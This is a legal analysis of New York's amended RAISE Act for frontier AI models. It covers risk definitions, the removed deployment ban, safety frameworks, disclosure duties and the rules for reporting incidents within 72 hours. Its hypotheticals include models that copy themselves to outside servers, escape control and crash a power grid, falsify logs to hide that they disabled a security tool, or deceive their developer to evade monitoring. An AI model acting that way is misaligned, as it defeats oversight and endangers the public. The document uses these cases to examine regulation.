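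A model that copies itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions is clearly evading control. A model that misunderstands an instruction probably isn't, since "evading" suggests more than a mistake. A model that openly refuses a user's order to stop is harder to classify. Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adds that the evasion must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition belongs to the definition of a reportable incident. Including it in the definition of catastrophic risk would make that definition circular.

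### From a harm to a risk

The June 2025 bill used the term "critical harm" for an event, such as 100 deaths, while the amended law uses "catastrophic risk" for the possibility of a harmful event. The change matters less because the bill's main duties already concerned an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and so applied before anyone was hurt.

The more important change is from an "unreasonable" risk to a "foreseeable and material" one. Under the old wording, a developer could have defended a risk as reasonable because the model was very useful or because further precautions would have cost too much. That argument has no obvious place in the new test, which depends on whether someone could have anticipated the risk and whether it is large enough to matter.

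The amended law does not give a probability at which a risk becomes material. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, which most people would call material, but a developer could argue that the chance is too remote. In practice, large frontier developers will make the first judgment, because they set their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

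Because the amended law defines only the risk, it also leaves a gap. If a model causes 200 deaths that nobody could have foreseen, there was arguably no catastrophic risk. Under the June 2025 bill, those deaths could have been a critical harm whether or not anyone foresaw them, unless another person had inflicted them.

When a person had inflicted the harm, the old bill attributed it to the developer only if three conditions were met:

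- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

These conditions did not apply when a model acted alone, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the amendments, presents them as the RAISE bill's general standard for harm. They would still have applied to nearly every weapons case, because a person normally builds or releases the weapon.

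The second condition was the hardest to meet. Suppose a model has 100 million users and there is a one-in-50 chance that one of them will use it to make a biological weapon. The misuse is foreseeable but not probable. The old bill might not have covered this risk, while the amended law would cover it if it is material. Dropping the condition widened the law considerably, possibly more than lowering the casualty threshold did. A developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but that argument is no longer part of the definition.

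### What the new definition excludes

The amended law also excludes three kinds of risk that the June 2025 bill did not expressly exclude.

The first exclusion covers risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". The public source cannot be another foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that combines facts from 40 published papers into one set of working instructions. The better reading is that it does not, because the instructions themselves are not public.

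The second exclusion is for risk from lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use of a model. It does not mention state or foreign governments, and it is unclear how far it protects a private contractor working for a federal agency.

The third exclusion covers harm caused by a model together with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

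### Four events under both definitions

These examples assume that both versions cover the developer and the model, and that the danger was foreseeable and material beforehand.

| Event | Critical harm? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack kills 60 people | No | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help |
| A model steals $1.5 billion in 30 linked thefts | Yes | Unclear |
| A model's false report cuts share values by $2 billion | Unclear | No |
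| A model escapes control, disables a power company and causes 120 deaths | Probably | Yes |

The chemical attack, with 60 deaths and no serious injuries, falls short of the old threshold. With 40 serious injuries as well, it would reach the required 100, but the attorney general would then have to satisfy the three conditions, because people carried out the attack. Under the amended law, 60 deaths are enough, and the dispute would be about what the model contributed. If the model only repeated instructions from a public website, the exclusion for public information would apply. If the attackers had used guns instead, neither the old nor the amended definition would cover the attack merely because a model had helped them plan it.

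Suppose a model acting without supervision takes $50 million from each of 30 banks over six weeks. The old bill covered crimes that require intent, as theft does, and nothing in it prevented adding the losses together, so this was a critical harm. The amended law also covers theft, but the loss must arise from "a single incident", a term it does not define. The attorney general could argue that one model carrying out one plan is one incident. The developer could answer that "single" must exclude some cases, and that thefts from 30 banks on different days are an obvious example.

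New York courts have faced a similar problem in insurance cases. After the September 11 attacks, juries had to decide whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one "occurrence" or two, and reached different answers for different groups of insurers. The new state office could reduce the uncertainty by defining "single incident" in its rules. Without a definition, the law may cover a model that steals a large amount at once but not one that steals the same amount slowly from many victims.

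**The stock-market loss.** Suppose an unsupervised model publishes a false report that a large company is bankrupt, and the company's shares lose $2 billion in value. Section 1423 of the amended law excludes this loss because it is only a loss in the value of equity. The old bill had no such exclusion, but a court might still not have found damage to "rights in money or property", because the shareholders would have kept the same rights in the same shares. The old bill also required the model's conduct to match a penal-law crime, such as a scheme to defraud.

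The amended law does, however, cover a model that tricks the investors into sending $1.2 billion to an account it controls, because they have then lost property through theft by false pretense.

Suppose a model under test copies itself to an outside server, takes over a power company's computers to get more computing power, and crashes the systems that run the grid. The blackout kills 120 people. The amended law applies because the model evaded its developer's control. Under the old bill, the attorney general would have had to show that a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The attorney general could probably have shown this if the model broke into the computers, but it would be arguable if the model entered with a valid password and caused the crash by accident.

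If the blackout killed 70 people instead of 120, only the amended law would apply. If it killed or seriously injured nobody, cost businesses $3 billion in sales, and damaged only $200 million of equipment, the amended law probably would not count it as a catastrophe. The attorney general would have had a somewhat better argument for counting it under the old bill, which referred to "rights in money."

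## The deleted ban on releasing dangerous models and what replaced it

Section 1421 of the June 2025 bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ..." The amendment removed this ban. Instead, large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but they decide how much risk the plan allows.

Lawmakers also dropped the requirement to keep detailed test records and the attorney general's right to see the safety plan almost unredacted, both of which were ways to check a developer's judgment. But developers must now publish more about each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and follow a broader rule against misleading statements.

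### How the ban would have worked

In the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill, subdivision 2 of section 1421 banned the release of dangerous models. Subdivision 1 separately required a developer to have appropriate safeguards against the danger before deploying a model.

The two duties overlapped, but the ban would have mattered most when the best available safeguards were not good enough. Suppose a lab's model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and the best filters block 95 percent of attempts. A lab that installed those filters could argue that its safeguards were appropriate, because nobody had better ones. The ban would still have stopped it from releasing the model if the remaining 5 percent left an unreasonable risk.

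Under the bill, the developer would have tested the model and made the first judgment about its risk, without needing a license or state approval. Before release, it would have had to publish its safety and security protocol and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Neither would have had to reply, and there was no waiting period, so the developer could have sent the protocol just before release. The attorney general could then have sued before anyone was hurt, but would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The court could have ordered the company to stop, a remedy missing from the amended law's penalty section.

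About a month before the vote, Bores explained the arrangement in *The RAISE Act*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the state was largely letting companies "grade their own homework" by having them write a standard before they were under commercial pressure and then apply it. The interview covered an earlier print of the bill, which had the same ban but also required audits.

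The ban applied whenever deploying a model would create an unreasonable risk, whatever the company's tests had found, so a company that ran three easy tests and found nothing could still have broken it. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, later described it more narrowly, as covering models that companies' "own tests find" too dangerous. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it the same way in October 2025. The broader rule was better, because a ban that depended on a company's own findings would have rewarded companies for not looking for dangers.

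The ban also seems to have applied after release, because "deploy" included making a model available, and a company that runs a model on its own servers does that every day. If users had found a way around the filters months later, the company would have had to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A company that had published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, could not have done either.

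### What counted as deploying a model

The June 2025 bill defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. A company that used its model to answer staff questions, manage its network or write its billing software was therefore deploying it, even if no customer had access. The ban applied to that use, and the company needed a protocol before it began.

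Supporters of the bill sometimes missed that it covered internal use. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, blogger Zvi's clause-by-clause reading, explains "deploying" as giving a third party access. On the podcast, Labenz had also assumed that the bill excluded internal use. Bores corrected him and said he thought more of the risk was now coming from internal deployments.

Using a finished model internally to help build the next one may have counted as deployment. The exception for development covered only "the frontier model", meaning the one in use. The drafters added "other frontier models" to the exception for evaluation but not to the one for development. On a literal reading, an engineer who asked one model to write training code for its successor was deploying the first model. A developer could have argued that lawmakers meant to exempt development generally, and Bores's summary in the interview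 was loose enough to support that.

In the amended law, "deploy" means only making a frontier model available to a third party. The New York State Senate's text of S8828 excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, so a company can send a model to an outside testing firm without deploying it. But a company might also give a model to 10,000 customers, call it a beta test and argue that its main purpose was evaluation. The law does not limit the number of testers or the length of a test.

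The definition is also unclear about corporate groups. The law uses "affiliate" to add up a group's revenue but does not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. A research subsidiary that gives a model to its parent company's 150,000 employees may or may not have deployed it.

Under the amended law, a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing anything about it. Two other duties still apply to internal use, one in the framework and one in the summaries sent to the state.

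### Was "unreasonable risk" too vague?

Opponents of the ban argued mainly that a company could not know in advance what "unreasonable" meant. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) told Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association, that the bill's standards were "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. He warned that developers would be liable for "unforeseen, creative misuses" by other people. That warning was overstated, because the bill's definition of critical harm excluded misuse by others that was not reasonably foreseeable.

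Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, made a more careful case against the ban, also based on an earlier print of the bill. He called the ban "a sea of gray area" and asked how a lab could establish before release that a model was safe enough, when models develop unexpected abilities and interact unpredictably with one another. He expected labs to protect themselves by writing ever-longer test reports, at disproportionate cost to medium-sized firms. He also worried about how courts would apply the ban, because researchers had not agreed on which precautions were adequate, state judges often had little training in AI, and later courts might feel bound by the first rulings.

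The AI Alliance, arguing for developers of open models, also called the standard "subjective" and pointed out that a developer cannot control what people do with a model after publishing it. Bores told Labenz that the bill was neutral between open and closed models and only required companies to consider the risk of their chosen release method. Labenz answered that a neutral rule would still make open release harder, since a developer can monitor a hosted model but not a downloaded one. He was right, but whether this counts against the ban depends on whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and Bores thought most people would agree that some are.

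The general reply to the vagueness objection is that courts apply reasonableness standards all the time. Bores said the "reasonable person" test was well established and that about as many people had asked him for less specific rules as for more specific ones. Salib (2025) replied to Frazier in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, arguing that all laws contain some vague terms, so an objection to vagueness in general would count against any law.

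Salib also relied on the legal distinction between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. A rule is easier to follow, but whoever writes it has to know what to require. Salib argued that standards have some advantages in a field like AI, where nobody yet knows the best precautions. The bill let companies choose among thousands of possible safeguards, which he thought was less burdensome than having regulators choose for them.

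Bores cited a New York precedent in his op-ed. State law requires companies that handle consumer data to keep reasonable security measures, and the attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements against companies that did not. The comparison is useful but limited. Data breaches happen constantly, so lawyers and security staff have a long record of what went wrong and what would have prevented it, but there is no comparable record of AI models causing 100 deaths through weapons or automated crime. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", which he said was a common issue for many laws.

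A calculation shows where the difficulty lies. New York courts deciding whether someone was careless weigh how likely an injury was, how serious it would be and how much it would have cost to avoid. Take a model that might cause a pandemic killing 10 million people, the round figure Labenz used for COVID. Count each life at $10 million, and suppose that a safeguard costing $50 million would halve the chance:

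- If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, and halving it is worth $500 million. Releasing the model without the safeguard looks unreasonable.
- If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $10 million, and halving it is worth $5 million. The safeguard costs ten times what it saves.

A hundredfold error in the probability reverses the answer, and nobody can measure such probabilities accurately enough to rule out an error that large. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and such trials can't be run for pandemics.

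So Frazier's objection is strong for enormous but unlikely risks, and weak for the cases the attorney general would most likely have brought. For example, if a company's tests showed its model coaching beginners through making a pathogen, and the company released it without safeguards anyway, a court would not need a precise probability to call that unreasonable. The penalties were also civil fines, and a company unsure about a model could have added safeguards or delayed its release.

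The amended law preserves duties under other laws, so even without the ban, people injured by a model may still be able to sue its developer for negligence. Such a claim would also depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, but it normally can't be brought until someone has been hurt. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should develop negligence law step by step to deal with foundation models.

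### The frontier AI framework

In the podcast interview, Labenz suggested a softer version of the bill that would require the safety plan and put less weight on judging what was reasonable. Bores objected that the law would still need standards for the plan, because otherwise a company could submit one sentence about building artificial general intelligence. The amended law is close to Labenz's version, but it addresses Bores's objection by listing what a plan must cover.

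Under S8828, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects:

1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
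3. Applying safeguards based on the results
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new public disclosures
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft, including by insiders
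8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Governing the company so that it carries out these processes
10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The fourth subject is the closest thing left to the ban. A developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, but it may deploy the model regardless of what the review finds, unless its own framework forbids it. S8828 does not require developers to provide a warning as part of their safety plan, although Route Fifty reported in December that the agreed language would. The closest requirement is to publish a summary of the risk assessments when the model is released.

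The old protocol had to cover fewer subjects but meet a higher standard. It had to describe "reasonable" protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm," so a plan that would obviously fail to reduce the risk was not a valid protocol. The amended law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The attorney general could argue that a plan with no mitigation isn't a framework, but a plan with weak mitigation probably qualifies.

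The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance and to cover attacks by "sophisticated actors", which Bores said included nation states. The framework must describe governance and security practices, but the amendments dropped both of those specific requirements.

#### "Handles" and "in detail"

Supporters of the final deal pointed to its wording. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' announcement, listed the duty to describe safety plans in detail among the law's achievements. Route Fifty reported two changes from California's law, and the two bills confirm both. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while in S8828 it "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

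"In detail" is probably the more useful change. A large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a fine, and a framework with two sentences on cybersecurity is easier to call noncompliant in New York than in California. The change also improves on the June 2025 bill, which used "in detail" only for the testing procedure.

"Handles" might matter for the fifth subject, the use of third parties. A company could comply with California's wording by writing that its approach is to do all testing itself. In New York, the attorney general could argue that a company can't describe how it handles using third parties if it uses none. That argument depends heavily on one verb, though, and a court might well decide that the two words mean the same thing.

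Neither word affects how safe the plan has to be, so a company could describe in detail how it intends to accept a large risk.

#### Promises a company can break and promises it can change

The duty to comply makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework prohibits releasing a model above a certain biological threshold until an outside laboratory has tested it, releasing the model untested violates the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The June 2025 bill required companies to "implement" their protocols, which had much the same effect, but the amended law explicitly lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a ground for a fine.

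If a company writes in its framework only that it "may consider" outside testing, it breaks no promise by skipping the test. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid firm promises, which create legal risk. If two companies release the same untested model, only the one that promised testing can be fined for it. The requirement that frameworks be detailed limits this somewhat, as do customers and journalists who compare them, but a careful lawyer will still prefer "may consider" to "will not release".

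A company can also change the promises in its framework. Under the amended law, it must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The June 2025 bill also required an annual review, and specified that the review had to account for changes in the models' capabilities and in industry best practices. It required companies to publish material changes but, unlike the amended law, set no deadline and required no justification.

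Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of a developer that has loosened its own plan. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary document that sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

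New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, and the policy had been Anthropic's framework under it, continuing development without adequate safeguards would have been a violation while the pledge stood. Once Anthropic had rewritten the policy, the same conduct would have been lawful, provided that the company published the new version and a justification on time. The law sets no standard for the justification, so it would have been enough to say that competitors would otherwise overtake the company.

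The ban in the June 2025 bill did not depend on what a company had promised, so changing a protocol could not have made it lawful to release a model that created an unreasonable risk. But the pledge Anthropic dropped was about pausing development, and the bill's definition of "deploy" excluded training and developing a model. Anthropic could therefore have continued training a dangerous model, though the ban would have kept it away from customers and out of most internal use.

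With 30 days to publish changes, a company could also loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser version on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the published version until it published the new one. That seems the better reading, because the duty is to publish and comply with the same document. The law does not settle the point, but the new office could do so in its rules.

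### Records, reports and statements

Most of the other changes concern paperwork, and here the amendments took from the attorney general and gave to the public.

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the safety plan to the state | Redacted copy to two agencies, and a nearly full copy on request | No duty to send it |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No duty to keep them |
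| Test results | No duty to publish them | Summary published at or before release |
| Internal use | Counted as deployment, with exceptions | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Redactions | No duty to explain them | Developer must describe and justify them |
| Unredacted safety plan | Kept while the model is deployed, plus five years | Redacted information kept for five years |
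| False statements | Knowing ones, in or about the required documents | Any about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith |

#### What the attorney general lost

The June 2025 bill required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to make these records when reasonably possible and keep them until five years after the model's deployment ended. They did not have to publish the records or send them to anyone, so the records' main use would have been as evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit.

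The detail matters because a test result depends heavily on the test's setup. Testers often give a model "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Labenz noted in The Cognitive Revolution that evaluators commonly admit their scaffolding could be better, so the model might be capable of more than the test showed. A report that a model failed 20 out of 20 dangerous tasks is hard to interpret without the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method. With those details, another team could rerun the test and might find that the model completes half the tasks when it has better tools.

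*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked why the bill required five years of records if a company's safety protocols were working. People outside the company would need those records to find out whether the protocols were working. The paper also asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate reasonableness test. Lawmakers dropped the audit before the June vote, so that objection no longer applied. The ban and the records then had to replace much of what the auditor would have done.

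The attorney general also lost the right to see more of a developer's safety protocol than the public does. Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general and the homeland security division could ask for the protocol at any time, and the developer could redact only what federal law required. Under the amended law, they get only the published version. The attorney general could still seek the redacted text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would need grounds to start one, and those might be in the redacted text. The new office can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which could restore part of this access.

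The amended act regulates redactions more closely than the June 2025 bill did. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must then describe the nature of what it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Under the June 2025 bill, a developer could delete a page on trade-secret grounds without explanation. The new retention period is shorter, however. For a model on the market for four years, the June 2025 bill required the developer to keep the full protocol for at least nine years.

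#### What the public gained

The main addition is a transparency report, in which all frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. The "system cards" or "model cards" that many developers already publish with new models satisfy the duty if they contain the required information.

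Bores told Transformer that one motive for the RAISE Act was that companies had released models without public safety cards, despite commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The findings in S8828 similarly state that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information. Yet the June 2025 bill did not require a report on each model, so the public could have read a company's testing plan without learning the results.

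The new report has its own weaknesses. It covers only assessments made under the developer's framework, so a developer whose framework calls for few assessments has little to report. The framework also sets out how the developer decides whether an update is substantial enough to need a new report. Developers may publish the report when they release the model, which leaves outsiders no time to respond beforehand. A developer can legally release a model on the same day it reports that the model failed every safety test, as long as its framework allows the release.

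Even so, a company that did this would have told its customers, its insurers and anyone who later took it to court what it knew. That disclosure has some value if the model can be withdrawn from use, but it may come too late to help if anyone can copy the model's weights.

#### Summaries of internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This duty partly makes up for the narrower definition of "deploy". It goes further than the June 2025 bill in one respect, because it has no exception for a company's work on developing the model itself.

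Cooley describes this duty as matching California's, but the two differ slightly. A developer in California can set its own alternative schedule and tell the state. It could, for example, choose to report every nine months and defend that as reasonable. A developer in New York must report every three months unless the office agrees to its request for a different schedule.

The law requires a company to summarize "any assessment" but does not directly order it to assess internal use each quarter. The company's framework must describe how it assesses those risks, though, so a company that promised quarterly assessments and skipped them would violate the duty to comply with its framework. A company that promised an annual assessment might have nothing to send in three quarters out of four.

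The office must keep the summaries confidential and limit access to authorized staff. However, section 1422's exemption from New York's freedom-of-information law contains a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422 itself. In SB 53, the cross-reference names the section that contains the equivalent duty, so the drafters probably moved the duty without updating the reference. A journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably read it as lawmakers evidently meant it, and the ordinary exemption for trade secrets might protect much of the content anyway.

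#### Misleading statements

The June 2025 bill prohibited a large developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding" the documents that section 1421 required. The amended law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements in any setting about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks.

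Suppose a chief executive tells a television interviewer that the company's model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, after the company's own tests showed that it can. The old rule would have covered the interview only if the executive was talking about one of the required documents. The new rule covers the interview regardless, and would also cover a blog post, a sales presentation or testimony to a legislature.

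The attorney general also no longer has to prove that the company knew the statement was false. The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances", so the company could still be in violation if an executive sincerely believed the claim but had not asked the safety team. Opponents found the word "reasonable" hard to work with in the ban, but here it is part of a defense for the company.

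These disclosure rules may be more exposed to a constitutional challenge than the old ones because they require companies to publish more about the dangers of their products. Hedger, who wanted Hochul to veto the original bill, had complained that it was vague, and the amendment addressed that by deleting the ban. But he also argued that making companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech. He cited a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for western states, accepted a similar argument from NetChoice against a California law. That decision does not bind courts in New York.

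The new rule covers statements but, unlike the old one, does not mention omissions. A statement that misleads by leaving out a crucial fact would still break the rule, but silence probably would not. A company that discovers a danger in a model it is using internally can keep quiet in public until it releases the model. At that point, a large frontier developer has to summarize the results.

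## Incident reports: the deadline that stayed and the definition that narrowed

The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, the same deadline as in the June 2025 bill and a fifth of the time California allows. But the amendments narrowed the list of events developers must report. The bill covered warning signs, such as the theft of a model that nobody had yet misused. Under the final version, most events count only once they have killed or injured someone.

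### When the clock starts

The table compares the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill with the amended law and with AGORA's copy of California's SB 53.

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | learns of the incident, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
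| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Redline used California's 15-day reporting deadline. Route Fifty reported that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident that a company reasonably believes has happened. That duty is worded almost identically in the June 2025 bill and the amended law. It is easy to miss because *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the announcement of the December signing from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, mentioned only the 72 hours after a company determines that an incident occurred.

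Suppose an automated monitor flags a model's behavior on Monday morning. At noon on Tuesday, two engineers find that the model falsified its activity logs to hide that it had switched off a security tool. The company's safety committee meets at 3 p.m. on Friday and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. Under the reasonable-belief trigger, the deadline probably runs from the engineers' finding, so the report is due at noon on Friday, three hours before the committee meets. If only the committee's conclusion counted, the report would be due at 3 p.m. the following Monday. In California, the company would have 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word.

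The amended law joins the two triggers with "or", which gives the company only a weak argument that meeting the later deadline is enough. Suspicion nearly always comes before a formal conclusion, so the reasonable-belief trigger would hardly ever matter on that reading. The National Law Review's compliance guide likewise warns companies not to assume that a report can wait for final confirmation.

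A company cannot delay the deadline by refusing to conclude that an incident occurred, because the clock starts when it learns facts that would support that conclusion. Neither version of the act defines when a company has learned something that only one junior engineer knows. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer, so the engineer's knowledge would probably count, though an alert that nobody has opened probably would not.

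The facts must also support a belief that every part of the definition is met. In the example, the engineers know that the model falsified its logs, but deception is reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could spend weeks, in good faith, deciding whether it does, which makes the 72-hour deadline much less effective.

Early reports will often be incomplete. Amended reports are optional, so a company that finds it understated an incident may leave the first report unchanged.

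### The 24-hour duty

Lawmakers took the 24-hour reporting duty from SB 53. If a frontier developer discovers that a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The June 2025 bill had no such rule. It also didn't require companies to report threats they believed were imminent, although Route Fifty reported that it did and so went further than the final deal.

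DFS reads the law to mean that the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which relays the department's official page. But the law makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which could also mean that a company that has called the police need not report to the state.

The 24-hour duty to report imminent danger has a larger weakness, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on Monday and on Tuesday post a video promising to use the model in a nerve agent attack. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and so far it has not. The amended law therefore doesn't require the developer to tell the police within 24 hours or DIGIT within 72. Almost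 any company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

The 24-hour deadline also has a narrower trigger than the 72-hour deadline for ordinary reports. It starts only when the developer "discovers" the danger, while the 72-hour deadline can start with a reasonable belief.

### What counted as an incident, and what counts now

In the June 2025 bill, a "safety incident" was a known case of critical harm or an event of one of these kinds:

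- A frontier model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested.
- A model's weights escaped, or someone stole, maliciously used, accidentally released or gained unauthorized access to them.
- Technical or administrative controls failed critically.
- Someone used a frontier model without authorization.

These four kinds of event counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm."

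The amended law uses SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which the New York State Senate's text reproduces almost word for word. It also has four parts:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
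- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Readers can easily find the wrong list of incident types. An analysis in the National Law Review, for example, gives the bill's types alongside the new DFS office, although no version of the law contains both.

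| Event | Safety incident (June 2025 bill)? | Critical safety incident (amended law)? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody has come to harm | Yes, if it shows increased risk | No |
| A model breaks out of a test environment without hiding it | Yes, if it shows increased risk | No, unless it injures someone |
| A safety filter fails for a week, and users get advice on making weapons | Yes, if it shows increased risk | No, unless a catastrophe follows |
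| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring | Yes, if it shows increased risk | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model escapes control of a warehouse robot, which breaks a worker's arm | Only if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Yes |
| A model causes 200 foreseeable deaths in an unsupervised cyberattack | Probably | Yes |

The theft of model weights is the most serious omission, because the developer cannot take a stolen copy back. A thief could use the model a year later in another country, and the developer might never connect the resulting injuries to the theft. If it did, the 72-hour deadline would start only then, long after the state could have helped recover the weights or prepared for their misuse.

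The new definition is broader in one respect, as the warehouse case shows. "Bodily injury" to a single person is enough when loss of control causes it, whereas the bill would have covered such an accident only if it was evidence of a wider danger.

The wording on catastrophic risk is less clear. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who makes a chemical weapon that could kill 200 people, and the attack kills three. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, so the natural reading is that it materializes only when harm on that scale happens. On that reading, the developer would not have to report the attack under this part of the definition. The attorney general could argue, however, that a catastrophic risk did materialize and that three people died as a result.

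The shorter list has some advantages. The bill required evidence of "an increased risk" without specifying how large the increase had to be. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often take actions nobody asked for, and a company would have had three days to decide whether each one revealed a slightly greater chance of disaster. A cautious company might have reported dozens of trivial events. The new definition is easier to apply when someone has been injured, because the developer can usually tell that an injury occurred.

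But flooding is a minor danger when only a handful of companies have to report and the agency can tell them what to leave out. In other industries, incident reports are valuable largely because they cover near misses. In American aviation, for example, NASA collects reports from pilots and controllers about mistakes that hurt nobody, so that others can avoid repeating them. According to the findings at the start of S8828, the purpose of reporting is to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A definition that mostly requires an injury does little to inform them of emerging risks.

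### Are reports due only after harm?

Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that the June bill required disclosure once there was evidence of increased risk, while the governor's proposal, the Redline, would require it "only after the harm has occurred". The amended law uses the definition she described in the Redline.

The amended definition covers stolen weights, materialized catastrophic risks and loss of control only when they cause harm. Deception is the exception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring even if no one has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. This exception matters because a model that hides its conduct from its developer may be dangerous long before it injures anyone.

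The deception provision is also narrow. The model has to deceive the developer, and the deception has to be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, so a model that lies to a customer or tricks a bank's security staff does not qualify. If the developer set up a test to see whether the model would disable its monitoring, and the model did, the developer does not have to report the result, however alarming. The same behavior during an ordinary coding task would be reportable if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

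### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

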